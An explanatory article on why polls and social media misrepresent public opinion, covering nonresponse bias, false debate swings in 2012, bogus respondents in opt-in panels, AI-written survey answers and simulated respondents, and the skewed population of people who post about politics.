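The same finding casts some doubt on official estimates of volunteering, which also come from people who agreed to answer. Pew Research Center uses one of these estimates as a weighting target for its panel. But 87% of people respond to the official survey, so nonresponse can distort its results much less than those of an ordinary poll.

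Trust seems to work in a similar way. Keeter and colleagues found that telephone polls overrepresent people who trust their neighbors or talk with them regularly. Ekins, writing for the Cato Institute, another think tank, suggests that declining trust in institutions has made Republicans less willing to answer. Ekins cites research by Alexander Agadjanian showing that Republicans' trust has fallen considerably over about 40 years. That decline is consistent with the explanation, but a party-wide trend doesn't establish that distrustful Republicans are the ones refusing.

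Overrepresenting people who volunteer does little harm to most poll results. Keeter and colleagues found that volunteering has little connection with most opinions that pollsters measure. In their 2016 data, the excess of civically active people slightly raised measured support for Republicans and Donald Trump, if it had any effect. People usually suspect American polls of the opposite error.

Some differences also disappear once a pollster accounts for demographics. Pew Research Center (2021) reported that 22% of Trump's 2016 voters left its panel over the next four years, compared with 19% of Clinton and third-party voters. The demographic make-up of Trump's voters essentially explained the gap, so this loss was close to ignorable and ordinary weighting could repair most of it.

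Political interest can distort a poll even when both parties are represented in the right proportions, because engaged Democrats and Republicans may disagree with each other more than less attentive members of their parties do. Cavari told the Niskanen Center that as response rates fell, polls showed a wider gap between the parties on the economy, energy and immigration, even after controlling for the passage of time. The gap narrowed on foreign affairs, and there was no effect on civil rights or social welfare.

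Polarization and refusals rose over the same decades, so statistical controls cannot fully separate them. But a general rise in partisanship would not easily explain why measured disagreement on foreign affairs was lower when response rates were lower. Cavari attributes this to well-informed people paying more attention to nonpartisan experts on foreign policy, while less informed people follow their party's leaders.

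### False swings in 2012

So far, the people who answer have differed from the rest in a fairly constant way. Willingness to answer can also change from week to week, so a poll may show a swing in opinion that never happened.

In mid-September 2012, President Barack Obama led the Republican Mitt Romney by about 4 points in an average of polls. Obama did poorly in the first debate on October 3, and Romney led in nine of the twelve polls taken over the following week. Commentators concluded that millions of voters had changed their minds.

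Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, noticed that something else had changed in the polls. Pew Research Center had asked registered voters how they intended to vote and also how they had voted in 2008, when Obama ran against John McCain:

| | September 12–16 | October 4–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Will vote for Obama | 51% | 46% |
| Will vote for Romney | 42% | 46% |
| Voted for Obama in 2008 | 47% | 42% |
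| Voted for McCain in 2008 | 32% | 37% |

Between the two polls, Obama's lead over Romney fell by 9 points, and his lead over McCain in recalled vote (how respondents said they had voted in 2008) fell by 10. Since the 2008 result was fixed, either the second poll had reached more Republicans or the debate had changed how people remembered their own vote. These polls could not show which explanation was right, because each one interviewed different people.

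Gelman and colleagues ran a survey on the Xbox gaming platform to follow the same people over time. Participants gave their demographic details, party and ideology when they registered, and could then answer a new survey every day. The analysis covered 83,283 people who had responded at least once before the first debate. They completed 336,805 interviews, about four each.

The Xbox participants were a poor cross-section of voters, since 93% were men and 66% were under 30. Gelman and colleagues corrected for this with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), a method that estimates opinion in many small population groups and weights each estimate by the group's true size. They first adjusted only for sex, race, age, education and state. The adjusted estimates closely matched the published polls, including the steep fall in Obama's support after the debate.

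They then added party, ideology and 2008 vote to the model, and most of the swing disappeared. For two weeks after the debate, Democrats had been less likely to take the survey than Republicans with the same demographic traits. Participants had stated their party when they registered, so the debate could not have changed those answers.

An opt-in sample of gamers is weak evidence of how much support Obama had, but this one was used to measure change within a fixed group of people. When its results were adjusted in the same way as the published polls, they closely matched those polls, so the polls probably had the same problem. Gelman and colleagues conclude that the real swings in opinion were small and that changes in who responded accounted for most of the swings in the polls.

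Readers should be cautious about any sudden shift in the polls after a debate, scandal or party convention, because disheartened supporters may stop answering polls for a while but still vote as they intended.

### Democrats, Republicans and the 2026 midterms

The 2012 gap was temporary, and at first there was little sign of a lasting one. Keeter and colleagues matched the 40,182 working telephone numbers called for a 2016 survey with voter records, which gave them some information about the people who had not answered. Party affiliation did not appear to affect who took part, although frequent voters were more likely to take part.

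*Reluctant Republicans?* (2022), by Clinton, John Lapinski and Marc Trussler, found a different pattern in 2020 telephone polls from 12 states, which had drawn their samples from lists of registered voters. Among people whom interviewers reached, Democrats were 3 percentage points more likely to take the survey than Republicans and 6 points more likely than independents. These gaps remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender, race, place of residence, local support for Trump and the effects of COVID-19.

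A 3-point gap in cooperation rates between two parties' supporters distorts a poll more when fewer people cooperate overall. In a tied two-party race, cooperation rates of 51.5% and 48.5% would create a false 3-point lead, while rates of 21.5% and 18.5% would create a false lead of 7.5 points.

When Clinton and colleagues adjusted the polls as if all three groups had cooperated equally, the average error in the lead shrank by 4 points. Large errors remained in some swing states. In the interview, Clinton named Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and explained that the available records there are a poor guide to a voter's party. The errors may also have remained because the Republicans who answered differed from those who didn't, in which case balancing the parties would not be enough.

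The study measures only the difference between Democrats and Republicans, so it can't show whether Democrats were unusually eager or Republicans unusually reluctant. It also took place during a pandemic, so the size of the gap may not apply to other years. Pew Research Center had found no such pattern in 2016, but its *Why have polls underestimated Donald Trump?* (2025) describes the current era as one in which the people most likely to answer a poll are also the most likely to vote Democratic for president.

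Four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, the *Washington Post* published a Kansas poll it did not believe. As Talking Points Memo's *Poll-mageddon* recounts, the poll had the Republican senator Roger Marshall far behind Adam Hamilton. Democrats had been more eager than Republicans to talk to the *Post*. Pollsters often withhold such a result late in a campaign or adjust it to fit expectations, but the *Post* released the figures and explained the decisions behind them.

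Another survey in the state, Kansas Speaks, had already shown a similar imbalance. According to the local news outlet Hays Post (2025), its respondents tend to be older, whiter, more educated and more often female than the average voter, and since 2016 they have also been less likely to be Republican. The survey weighted its results by party for the first time in 2025.

A pollster who sees such an imbalance before a midterm still has to decide how much to correct for it. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, argues that the people most resistant to polls are usually disaffected voters who turn out when Trump is on the ballot. He thinks they avoid pollsters because they don't want to talk to them, not because they are embarrassed about their choice. If they also stay home in midterms, their absence from a midterm poll doesn't make the poll less accurate, which would explain why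 the errors linked to them did not appear in 2018 and 2022.

In August, Morris (2026) reported that pollsters were worried about errors in both directions. One fear was that survey-takers were too progressive, which would make polls overstate support for Democrats. The opposite fear was that people who still admitted to having voted for Trump in 2024 were more right-leaning than his voters as a whole. Most pollsters now weight by past vote, so they would be giving extra weight to Trump's most committed voters.

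## Can online volunteers, or simulated respondents, replace a random sample?

Because so few people answer random invitations, many pollsters now question people who sign up online, which costs far less. Instead of questioning people, some companies now ask a language model, an AI system that generates text, how members of the public would answer.

### How online polls find their respondents

An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to sign up or click through. The Undark magazine article *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* describes how polling firms advertise on social media, on search engines and in video games, offering cash or other rewards. Some firms keep their recruits in a panel. Others use river sampling, in which people who click on an advertisement or pop-up go straight to a survey. Marketplaces also pool people from many sources and sell access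 to them.

Online volunteers earn little per survey. YouGov, which supplied the data for Chooi's analysis of the 2024 election, gives 500 to 1,000 points for a short survey. A $15 gift card costs 25,000 points, so it takes 25 to 50 short surveys to earn one.

The pollster then tries to make these volunteers resemble the country, usually by setting quotas for traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and education, and weighting the results afterwards. Some firms, including YouGov, instead choose the panelists who most closely match the people on a target list.

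Members of a panel recruited by random sampling also answer mostly online, but they can join only by invitation. In one annual recruitment described by Undark, Pew Research Center wrote to 13,500 randomly chosen addresses and received about 4,000 replies. To keep the panel from filling with people who enjoy surveys, Pew invited only a quarter of those who replied, and 933 joined.

Opt-in panels also give people a much stronger financial incentive to cheat than randomly recruited panels do. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, then its vice president of methods, explains that Pew's panelists have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month, at about $11 per survey. Cheating could earn them about $22 a month. In her example of an opt-in cheater, someone with five fake accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, would make $30,000 a month. This is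 a hypothetical maximum because opt-in firms look for fake accounts, but the potential earnings attract fraud.

### Accuracy against official figures

In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults, about 5,000 from each of three probability-based panels and three opt-in suppliers. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compares their answers with 28 benchmarks from official records and large government surveys, on subjects such as voting, health, work and family life. The errors below are average absolute errors, which measure how far estimates were from the benchmarks, whether too high or too low.

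| | Probability-based panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| All adults (28 benchmarks) | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Adults aged 18 to 29 (25 benchmarks) | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Hispanic adults (25 benchmarks) | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |

Even the most accurate opt-in sample had a larger average error (5.0 points) than the least accurate probability-based panel (3.0 points), so the result doesn't depend on one bad supplier. Pew has a stake in the comparison because it runs one of the three probability-based panels. It also weighted all six samples with the method it had developed for that panel, which may not be the best method for opt-in data. But the other two panels belong to other organizations, and all three had similar errors.

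The opt-in samples did better on one benchmark, turnout in the 2020 election. All three probability-based panels overestimated it by 8 or 9 points, as one would expect, since polls overrepresent civically active people. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure and the third was 3 points too high.

### Bogus respondents

Much of the error in the opt-in samples probably came from bogus respondents, people who make no effort to answer truthfully and usually take surveys for the reward. The questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) asked about four government benefits: food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation. Only 0.1% of adults receive three or more of these in a year, but 6% to 9% of each opt-in sample claimed to, as did 15% to 18% of those who gave their age as under 30. Any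 recruitment method would be unlikely to find so many real recipients.

The same samples also had more yea-saying, the habit of answering "Yes" regardless of the question. On average, 8% of opt-in respondents said "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% in the probability-based panels.

A little algebra shows which results suffer most. Let b be the share of respondents who are bogus, y the share of bogus respondents who say "Yes", and t the share of genuine respondents who do. Then:

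measured share = (1 − b) × t + b × y

If a share b of a sample is bogus, a share y of those bogus respondents say "Yes", and the true share among genuine respondents is t, then the error (the measured share minus t) is b × (y − t). Suppose 10% of a sample is bogus and 60% of those respondents say "Yes". If half of genuine respondents hold an opinion, the poll shows 51%, which is one point too high. If only 3% hold it, the poll shows 8.7%, nearly three times the true share. Bogus respondents therefore distort estimates of rare opinions and behavior the most.

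Bogus respondents also distort results more in some groups than in others, because many claim to be young or Hispanic. Pollsters need more people from these groups, so claiming to belong to one may help a person qualify for a survey. The form may also contribute, since Hispanic ethnicity is often a yes-or-no question and the year-of-birth menu in the 2021 surveys had recent years at the top. Among people who gave their age as 65 or over, there were almost no yea-sayers, and the average opt-in error was only 2.6 points.

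Weighting can't fix this, because it relies on people describing themselves truthfully. If a sample has too few Hispanic respondents, the pollster gives extra weight to everyone who claims to be Hispanic, including those who are lying.

In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov made international news when it found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth." Pew Research Center suspected bogus respondents because the poll measured a rare opinion among young adults. It put the same question to 5,140 members of its own panel the following month, and 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024).

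The December poll also looked wrong on abortion. It found that 48% of young adults wanted abortion to be illegal always or except in special circumstances. When Pew repeated the question, it found 23%, and three other random-sample surveys from 2023 had put young people's opposition at 26% to 28%. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 had told Pew they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

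After YouGov examined its own data, its chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, told Undark that the team had relaxed its quality standards for people under 30 to get enough of them, and should have excluded about half of the group. If 3% of the genuine half agreed with the statement, the formula implies that 37% of the other half did. Bogus respondents could therefore have produced the headline without all saying yes. Pew's check still found some differences between the generations, with young adults less likely than older ones to say that Israel has a right to exist.

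### A religious revival that other surveys did not find

Another YouGov survey failed in a similar way in Britain. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*. The report used YouGov data to argue that 12% of people in England and Wales attended church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, and that attendance had risen among the young.

The British Social Attitudes survey, which draws its respondents at random from a list of postal addresses, found no revival in churchgoing. NatCen, the research institute that analyzes the survey, reported in *No revival in sight* (2026) that the share of adults attending a Christian service every week fell from 8% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. Among adults under 35, it stayed between 3% and 5%. The survey moved from home visits to the internet in 2020, and people may exaggerate their churchgoing more when an interviewer is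 present, so part of the fall may not be real. But that change can't explain why the surveys since 2020 show no revival among young people.

Shortly before Easter 2026, YouGov announced that some respondents to the survey had been fraudulent, enough to change the main result by "a few points". It blamed anti-fraud measures that staff had not used properly in 2024. The survey was also unusually vulnerable because it set joint quotas for age and ethnicity, to obtain enough young people from each ethnic group. Few genuine panelists belong to these groups, and fraudsters claim to belong to them in the hope of getting more surveys and rewards. YouGov apologized and promised to repeat the survey.

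The Bible Society withdrew its report. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* quotes the charity as having "repeatedly sought and received assurances" from YouGov about the method. The charity maintains that the findings may still be right, although this survey can't support them. YouGov acknowledges that the charity had no access to its fraud-detection tools, so the charity had to rely on YouGov's word.

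### Can pollsters remove bogus respondents?

Screening would solve the problem if it removed bogus respondents and kept genuine ones. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew study, tested three screening methods on an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults. The survey ran on November 14–19, 2024, just after the presidential election. Pew let everyone finish it and then worked out whom each method would have removed. For each method, Pew weighted the remaining respondents to match the adult population.

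Trap questions were the simplest method. Pew asked respondents whether they had done four things that almost nobody has done: used Fizzypress, an invented social network; received money from a railroad agency that closed in 1920; visited the International Space Station; and served on a Polar-class icebreaker. Between 6% and 10% of respondents said "Yes" to each, and 18% said "Yes" to at least one.

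The second method was Sentry, an automated system sold by CloudResearch, which also supplied the sample. Before the survey begins, Sentry asks a few questions to detect people who tend to agree with everything or aren't paying attention, checks whether a written answer fits its question, and looks for signs of fraud in the person's device and location. Nearly half of the respondents failed at least one check. Of those who failed, 70% had given an unsatisfactory written answer.

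The third method was voter-file matching. Pew asked respondents for their name and address and looked them up in a commercial database of registered voters. Political campaigns often use this method because they expect people who identify themselves to answer honestly. Only 49% agreed to give their details, and Pew found a match for 73% of those, which left 36% of the sample.

Nobody could know for certain which respondents were genuine, so Mercer compared signs of careless answering before and after each screen. One sign was yea-saying, or answering yes regardless of the question, and another was written answers that were gibberish, irrelevant, empty praise or apparently written by AI. A third was the effect of answer order, since attentive people would give much the same answers in either order. For example, 43% of respondents said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally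 when that answer came first, compared with 34% when it came second.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Automated prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | None | 1,963 (18%) | 5,369 (48%) | 7,137 (64%) |
| Said "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Same, ages 18 to 29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| Same, Hispanic adults | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
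| Problematic written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost unchanged |
| Average effect of answer order, 13 questions | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

The figures on yea-saying make the trap questions look more effective than they are, because those questions are designed to remove people who say "Yes" to absurd things. Answer order is a fairer test, and there too the trap questions and the prescreening cut the problem by about half. The prescreening removed far more people without doing clearly better, so it may have discarded many genuine respondents.

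Voter-file matching raised the share of yea-sayers because honest people often decline to give a stranger their name and address. Only 3% of those who declined were yea-sayers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Looking people up in the database didn't reduce the 12%, since the share was the same among matched respondents. Some bogus respondents had evidently supplied details, perhaps not their own, that matched a real voter. The method also removes genuine respondents who aren't registered to vote. Mercer notes that it may still be useful for other purposes, such as finding out who voted in past elections.

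All three screening methods made the survey less accurate on the presidential vote. Without screening, Trump and Harris were tied at 48%, while Trump's actual lead was about 2 points. Each method moved the result toward Harris, because bogus respondents had mostly claimed to have voted for Trump. Those who said "Yes" at least ten times favored him by 30 points.

In Pew's 2021 surveys, bogus respondents claimed to have voted for Joe Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points, so their excess support for Trump in 2024 was probably not a Republican bias. Mercer suggests that many name whoever won. In 2024, this error nearly canceled the genuine respondents' excess support for Harris, so a pollster who judged the data by the vote alone would have concluded that the unscreened sample was the best.

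A similar effect may explain why the opt-in samples estimated turnout so accurately in 2021. In the 2024 survey, the answer for people who had voted was listed last, and bogus respondents tend to choose answers near the top, so they would have lowered a turnout figure that was otherwise too high. Removing some of them with trap questions raised reported turnout among registered voters from 84% to 87%, further from Pew's better estimate of 77%.

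### The case for opt-in polls

Opt-in polls are cheap and fast. The political scientist Sunshine Hillygus told Undark that a short one can cost as little as $1 per response, while a high-quality random-sample survey costs 50 to 500 times as much. Pew collected the 11,114 responses for its screening test in six days, while its postal survey took months. A newspaper or charity with a small budget may be able to afford only an opt-in poll.

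Rivers also argues that random samples are no longer truly random. Drawing people at random does little to guarantee a representative sample if 98% of them refuse. On this view, every pollster works with volunteers and has to correct for it. YouGov's high rating from the website FiveThirtyEight, based partly on its record in elections, suggests that it corrects well.

Critics of opt-in polling accept part of this. According to *The Accuracy of Measurements*, a study comparing the two kinds of sample, an AAPOR task force concluded in 2013 that nonrandom samples had often done well in election polling, but the evidence was less clear in other fields. Kennedy agrees that the two kinds of poll may give similar estimates of what all adults think about, say, the president's performance.

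A good record in elections is weak evidence about other subjects, however. Both the Holocaust poll and the church survey came from a firm with a good election record. Bogus answers change the result least when each candidate has nearly half the vote, as in a close race. Most surveys are not about elections, and the pollster Gary Langer, who uses only random samples, calls pre-election polls "the flea on the elephant" of opinion research.

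Rivers's argument about response rates is stronger. In answer to it, Kennedy told Undark that random selection is valuable today mainly because it keeps bad actors out, and less because the chances of selection are known. This is a more modest claim than sampling theory would justify if everyone selected responded. Keeping bad actors out is a good reason to prefer an invitation-only panel, but it doesn't make up for the people who ignore the invitation.

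### Answers written by AI

The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that AI-generated answers can pass as human in online surveys. Measurements so far conflict on whether this happens often in real surveys.

A study from Prolific, a company that supplies people for online research, gave the lowest estimate. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's AI-detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In an earlier trial, the tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people.

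Prolific has a financial interest in that result, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. The study also used participants with good records, and the trial covered only five AI systems, so it provides little evidence about whether the tool would catch a system built to avoid detection. The answers the tool flagged were poor, much worse than those three AI chatbots gave to the same survey. They probably came from the simple scripted programs that have troubled online surveys for decades.

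Zhang and colleagues (2026) found higher rates of apparent AI responses, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Verified humans failed the study's AI-detection tests about 2% of the time, compared with 6% for respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If the tests caught every AI response and human respondents on each platform also failed 2% of the time, AI would account for about 4%, 8% and 39% of the responses. The true shares would be higher if some AI responses passed, and lower if ordinary respondents are more careless than the verified ones.

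Part of the disagreement is about what to count. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) separates three cases: a person who uses a chatbot to help with an answer, a program that completes a survey once someone gives it the link, and a program that maintains an account on a survey panel without human help. The difference matters because a person who has a chatbot write a comment may still choose their own answers to the other questions. Rothschild and colleagues argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second case, and that a program of the third kind would also have to build a believable history and pass checks across many surveys. The journal rejected their reply. One of the researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

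There is better evidence that humans produced most of the bad data in the past. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and colleagues studied suspicious accounts on Mechanical Turk between 2018 and 2023. When they showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% gave the Indian names. Video interviews confirmed that these were real people, often with little English, who took surveys for money. But AI has improved greatly since 2023. Andrew Gordon, Prolific's lead researcher, told Retraction Watch that it was hard to predict the situation even a couple of months ahead.

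### Simulated respondents

A pollster can also use AI openly, in place of respondents. The idea goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who called the method silicon sampling. They wrote a short first-person description of each participant in a long-running American election survey, using details such as age, race, gender, party and ideology. They gave each description to the language model GPT-3, had it complete a sentence about how that person voted, and compared the results with the votes participants had reported.

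The method still began with a survey of real people, which determined how many respondents of each kind to simulate. Berger, Gong and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Ash Center, describe newer tools that could also show each simulated person the news that someone like them would probably see, and account for local house prices or past turnout. They expect AI to eventually supply most survey answers, with humans supplying the rest.

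Their case is stronger than it may first appear. Pollsters already use statistical models to estimate the views of people who don't answer, and a language model can draw on far more information than the few traits used in ordinary weighting. It can also answer questions that no panel would have the patience for. Bruce Schneier, one of the four authors, told the radio program Marketplace that a campaign could show an AI 10,000 possible speeches and ask which it liked best.

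Kennedy reports that studies of these simulations, including some of Pew's own, have consistently found that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree.

When a simulation understates disagreement, the error can be easy to miss. Suppose the public consists of two equal groups, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a law, so that overall support is 50%. In the extreme case, a model gives every simulated person the most common answer in their group. It then shows 100% support in the first group and none in the second, but overall support is still 50%. If 60% of both groups supported the law, the same model would show 100% support overall. A simulation that matches a national total may therefore be badly wrong about the groups within it, or about another question. Adding more simulated people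 wouldn't fix this, just as a large sample didn't make the Facebook survey of vaccinations accurate.

Opinions also change after a model's training data ends. Schneier described a test in which simulated conservatives, asked about the invasion of Ukraine, expressed the traditional conservative hostility to Russia. The AI's training data predated a recent shift among real conservatives. More recent data would correct this mistake, but finding out that opinion has changed takes a new survey of real people, unless they have already made the change clear in some other way.

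## Whose views appear on social media?

People state opinions on social media without being asked, and a researcher can collect millions of their posts cheaply. But the collection includes a citizen's opinion only if the citizen has an account and posts about politics, and the researcher's search finds the post. The platform's ranking system, the software that decides which posts each user sees, may also show a post to many users or to few. The ranking therefore affects which opinions reach people who read a feed and researchers who collect popular posts, though a researcher who collects every post can ignore it.

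### How moderate skews combine

Suppose a country has a million supporters and a million opponents of a law. At each step, supporters are 1.25 times as likely as opponents to get through, and everyone who posts about the law does so once.

| Step | Supporters who pass | Opponents who pass | Supporters left | Opponents left | Supporters' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole public | – | – | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
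| Have an account | 25% | 20% | 250,000 | 200,000 | 56% |
| Post at all | 50% | 40% | 125,000 | 80,000 | 61% |
| Post about the law | 20% | 16% | 25,000 | 12,800 | 66% |
| Ranking system promotes the post | 50% | 40% | 12,500 | 5,120 | 71% |
| Search finds the post | 50% | 40% | 6,250 | 2,048 | 75% |

The skews multiply, so the ratio of supporters to opponents grows from 1 to 1.25⁵, or about 3.05. The usual formula would give these 8,298 posts a margin of error of about one point, but the result is 25 points too high. Skews can also offset each other. If opponents had the advantage at one of the five steps, supporters' final share would be 66%.

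### Who has an account

Pew Research Center's 2026 postal survey also asked US adults which platforms they ever use. The party columns include independents who lean toward a party.

| | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | High school or less | College graduates | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84% | 95% | 65% | 77% | 90% | 84% | 86% |
| Facebook | 70% | 69% | 59% | 67% | 70% | 74% | 68% |
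| Instagram | 51% | 79% | 21% | 42% | 59% | 47% | 56% |
| TikTok | 37% | 65% | 11% | 43% | 28% | 33% | 42% |
| Reddit | 25% | 40% | 6% | 12% | 36% | 20% | 32% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 18% | 31% | 7% | 14% | 22% | 20% | 19% |

Facebook's users resemble the public fairly closely in age and education. Reddit's users are much younger and more educated than the public, while TikTok's are younger and less educated. A researcher who switches platforms therefore studies a different part of the public.

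A platform's make-up can also change quickly. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, report that 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X in 2023. In 2025, 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did, and by 2026 the shares were nearly equal. Many of these users rarely look at the site, and only 10% of adults visited it daily in early 2025.

Smaller platforms can be far more lopsided. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) estimated users' politics from the news sites they linked to. It classified 75% of users who had shared at least five such links as left-leaning and 7% as right-leaning.

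In two British votes, Twitter users favoured the opposite side from everyone else. Number Cruncher Politics' *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* gives figures from the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, Twitter users voted 68% to 32% to remain, while everyone else voted 54% to 46% to leave. In the 2017 general election, Twitter users preferred Labour to the Conservatives by 54% to 27%, while everyone else preferred the Conservatives by 45% to 39%. Facebook users leaned the same way as Twitter users, but by much less.

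Number Cruncher Politics attributes the skew on Twitter to its users' demographic traits. Researchers could in principle correct for these traits by weighting, but posts rarely come with the author's age or education. On TikTok, 70% of US adult users have left their profile's "bio" field blank, according to Pew Research Center's *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*.

### Who writes the posts

Most people with an account write very little. In *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, Wojcik and Hughes (2019) linked the survey answers of 2,791 US adults to their Twitter accounts. The median user tweeted twice a month. The most active 10% had a median of 138 tweets a month and wrote 80% of all tweets by US adults.

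Newer data show that posting is similarly concentrated. The Star's *On Twitter, a minority of users are responsible for the majority* (2021) reports that 25% of US users wrote 97% of the tweets in Pew Research Center's 2021 data. In Pew's 2023 study of US adults on TikTok, the most active quarter produced 98% of the group's public videos, and about half of the group had never posted one. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that 49% of adult social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom treats that fall as only indicative because it changed its survey method.

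Concentration means that a large number of posts may represent few people. Take 1,000 users, of whom the most active 100 write 80% of the tweets. If activity is equal within each group, each of the 100 writes 0.8% of the tweets and each of the other 900 writes about 0.022%. Assuming that each user holds one opinion throughout, the precision of the whole collection equals that of a sample of 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

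1 / (100 × 0.008² + 900 × 0.00022²) ≈ 155 people

The number of tweets doesn't appear in the calculation, so collecting more from the same users wouldn't help.

However, concentration doesn't necessarily skew the result toward one side. Wojcik and Hughes found that 61% of the most active tenth of users were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 60% of other users. In both groups, 64% said that Black people are treated less fairly than white people. Pew found larger political differences when it looked at who tweeted about politics.

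### Who posts about politics

Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* analyzed a year of tweets, from June 2018 to June 2019, by 2,427 US adults with public accounts. Just 10% of users wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. People with strong feelings about President Trump wrote nearly all of them:

| View of Trump | US adults | Adults on Twitter | Tweets about national politics |
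|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove | 48% | 55% | 72% |
| Strongly approve | 29% | 15% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 23% | 30% | 3% |

Few of Trump's strong supporters used Twitter, but those who did tweeted about politics so often that they made up for much of the shortfall. People with milder views or none were nearly a quarter of the public but wrote only 3% of the political tweets.

The age skew reversed among political tweets. Adults under 30 wrote 20% of all tweets but only 4% of the political ones, while people aged 65 and over wrote 10% of all tweets and 33% of the political ones. A researcher therefore can't assume that a platform's political posts come from young people because its users are young.

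More recently, *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compared the 2020 and 2024 American National Election Studies, which survey US citizens at randomly drawn addresses. The paper weighted users by how often they said they posted about politics. Someone who posted several times a day counted for 20, and someone who never posted counted for zero.

On Twitter in 2020, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 points in this measure of posting. By 2024, Republican voters had a modest lead, a swing of roughly 50 points. The national popular vote shifted by about 6 points over the same period. X's users overall still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, but the Democrats among them were posting much less. The size of the swing is approximate because the measure relies on self-reports and a small number of frequent posters account for most of it.

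Törnberg also compared how warmly people rated the two parties on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger the gap between the two ratings, the more often people posted about politics, on both Facebook and X. Posting declined overall between 2020 and 2024, but this relationship remained, and on X it grew stronger.

### An experiment on who stays silent

Researchers usually can't study silent users, because they leave no posts to collect. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) avoided this problem in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* by setting up six private communities on Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion forums. They recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on the site and randomly assigned them to the communities. For four weeks in the summer of 2024, participants could discuss 20 political issues. Each week, the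 researchers surveyed participants, including those who had not commented, about what they thought of the discussions.

In total, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, an average of about 18 each, and the most active wrote 114. The other 189 wrote nothing. Some of them also ignored the weekly surveys, so the researchers left them out when they analyzed why people stayed silent.

Demographic traits did not significantly predict who stayed silent. Silent participants were more likely to see the group as toxic and polarized, and less likely to find it respectful or enjoy the discussions. Among those who did comment, however, people who perceived more toxicity and polarization wrote more, as did men and people with a strong interest in politics.

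Participants reported these perceptions during the discussions, so taking part may have partly shaped them. Someone who spends the week arguing may come to see the group as hostile. But if tolerance for conflict does determine who speaks, a researcher can't recover the views of people who stay silent by weighting posts on age and education.

Oswald and colleagues also tried to get more people to take part. In two communities, they paid participants $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment. This made participation somewhat more equal, but a minority still wrote most of the comments. In two others, they reminded people to stay civil and turned on Reddit's automatic moderation tools, but this changed neither how unequal participation was nor how toxic the comments were. The last two communities served as controls.

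The result for civility reminders is weak evidence against moderation. The comments were mild from the start, averaging 0.11 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers did not penalize people who ignored the reminders. The participants were mostly liberal, well educated and very interested in politics. They had also volunteered for a study of political discussion, so silence is probably more common in ordinary communities.

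### What the platform shows

Some posts are seen by far more people than others. *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) compared randomly selected users of X with the accounts those users retweeted. From June to October 2024, the retweeted accounts averaged 56.7 million impressions (views of their posts) each, compared with about 104,000 for the random users, a ratio of roughly 545 to 1. The paper's own figure is 175 to 1, but it uses the random users' impressions over a longer period.

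Attention can be just as concentrated within a single topic. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) examined 15,767 Arabic-language posts about Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed group, from one week in March 2026. The top 1% of the 8,148 accounts received 61.5% of all engagement.

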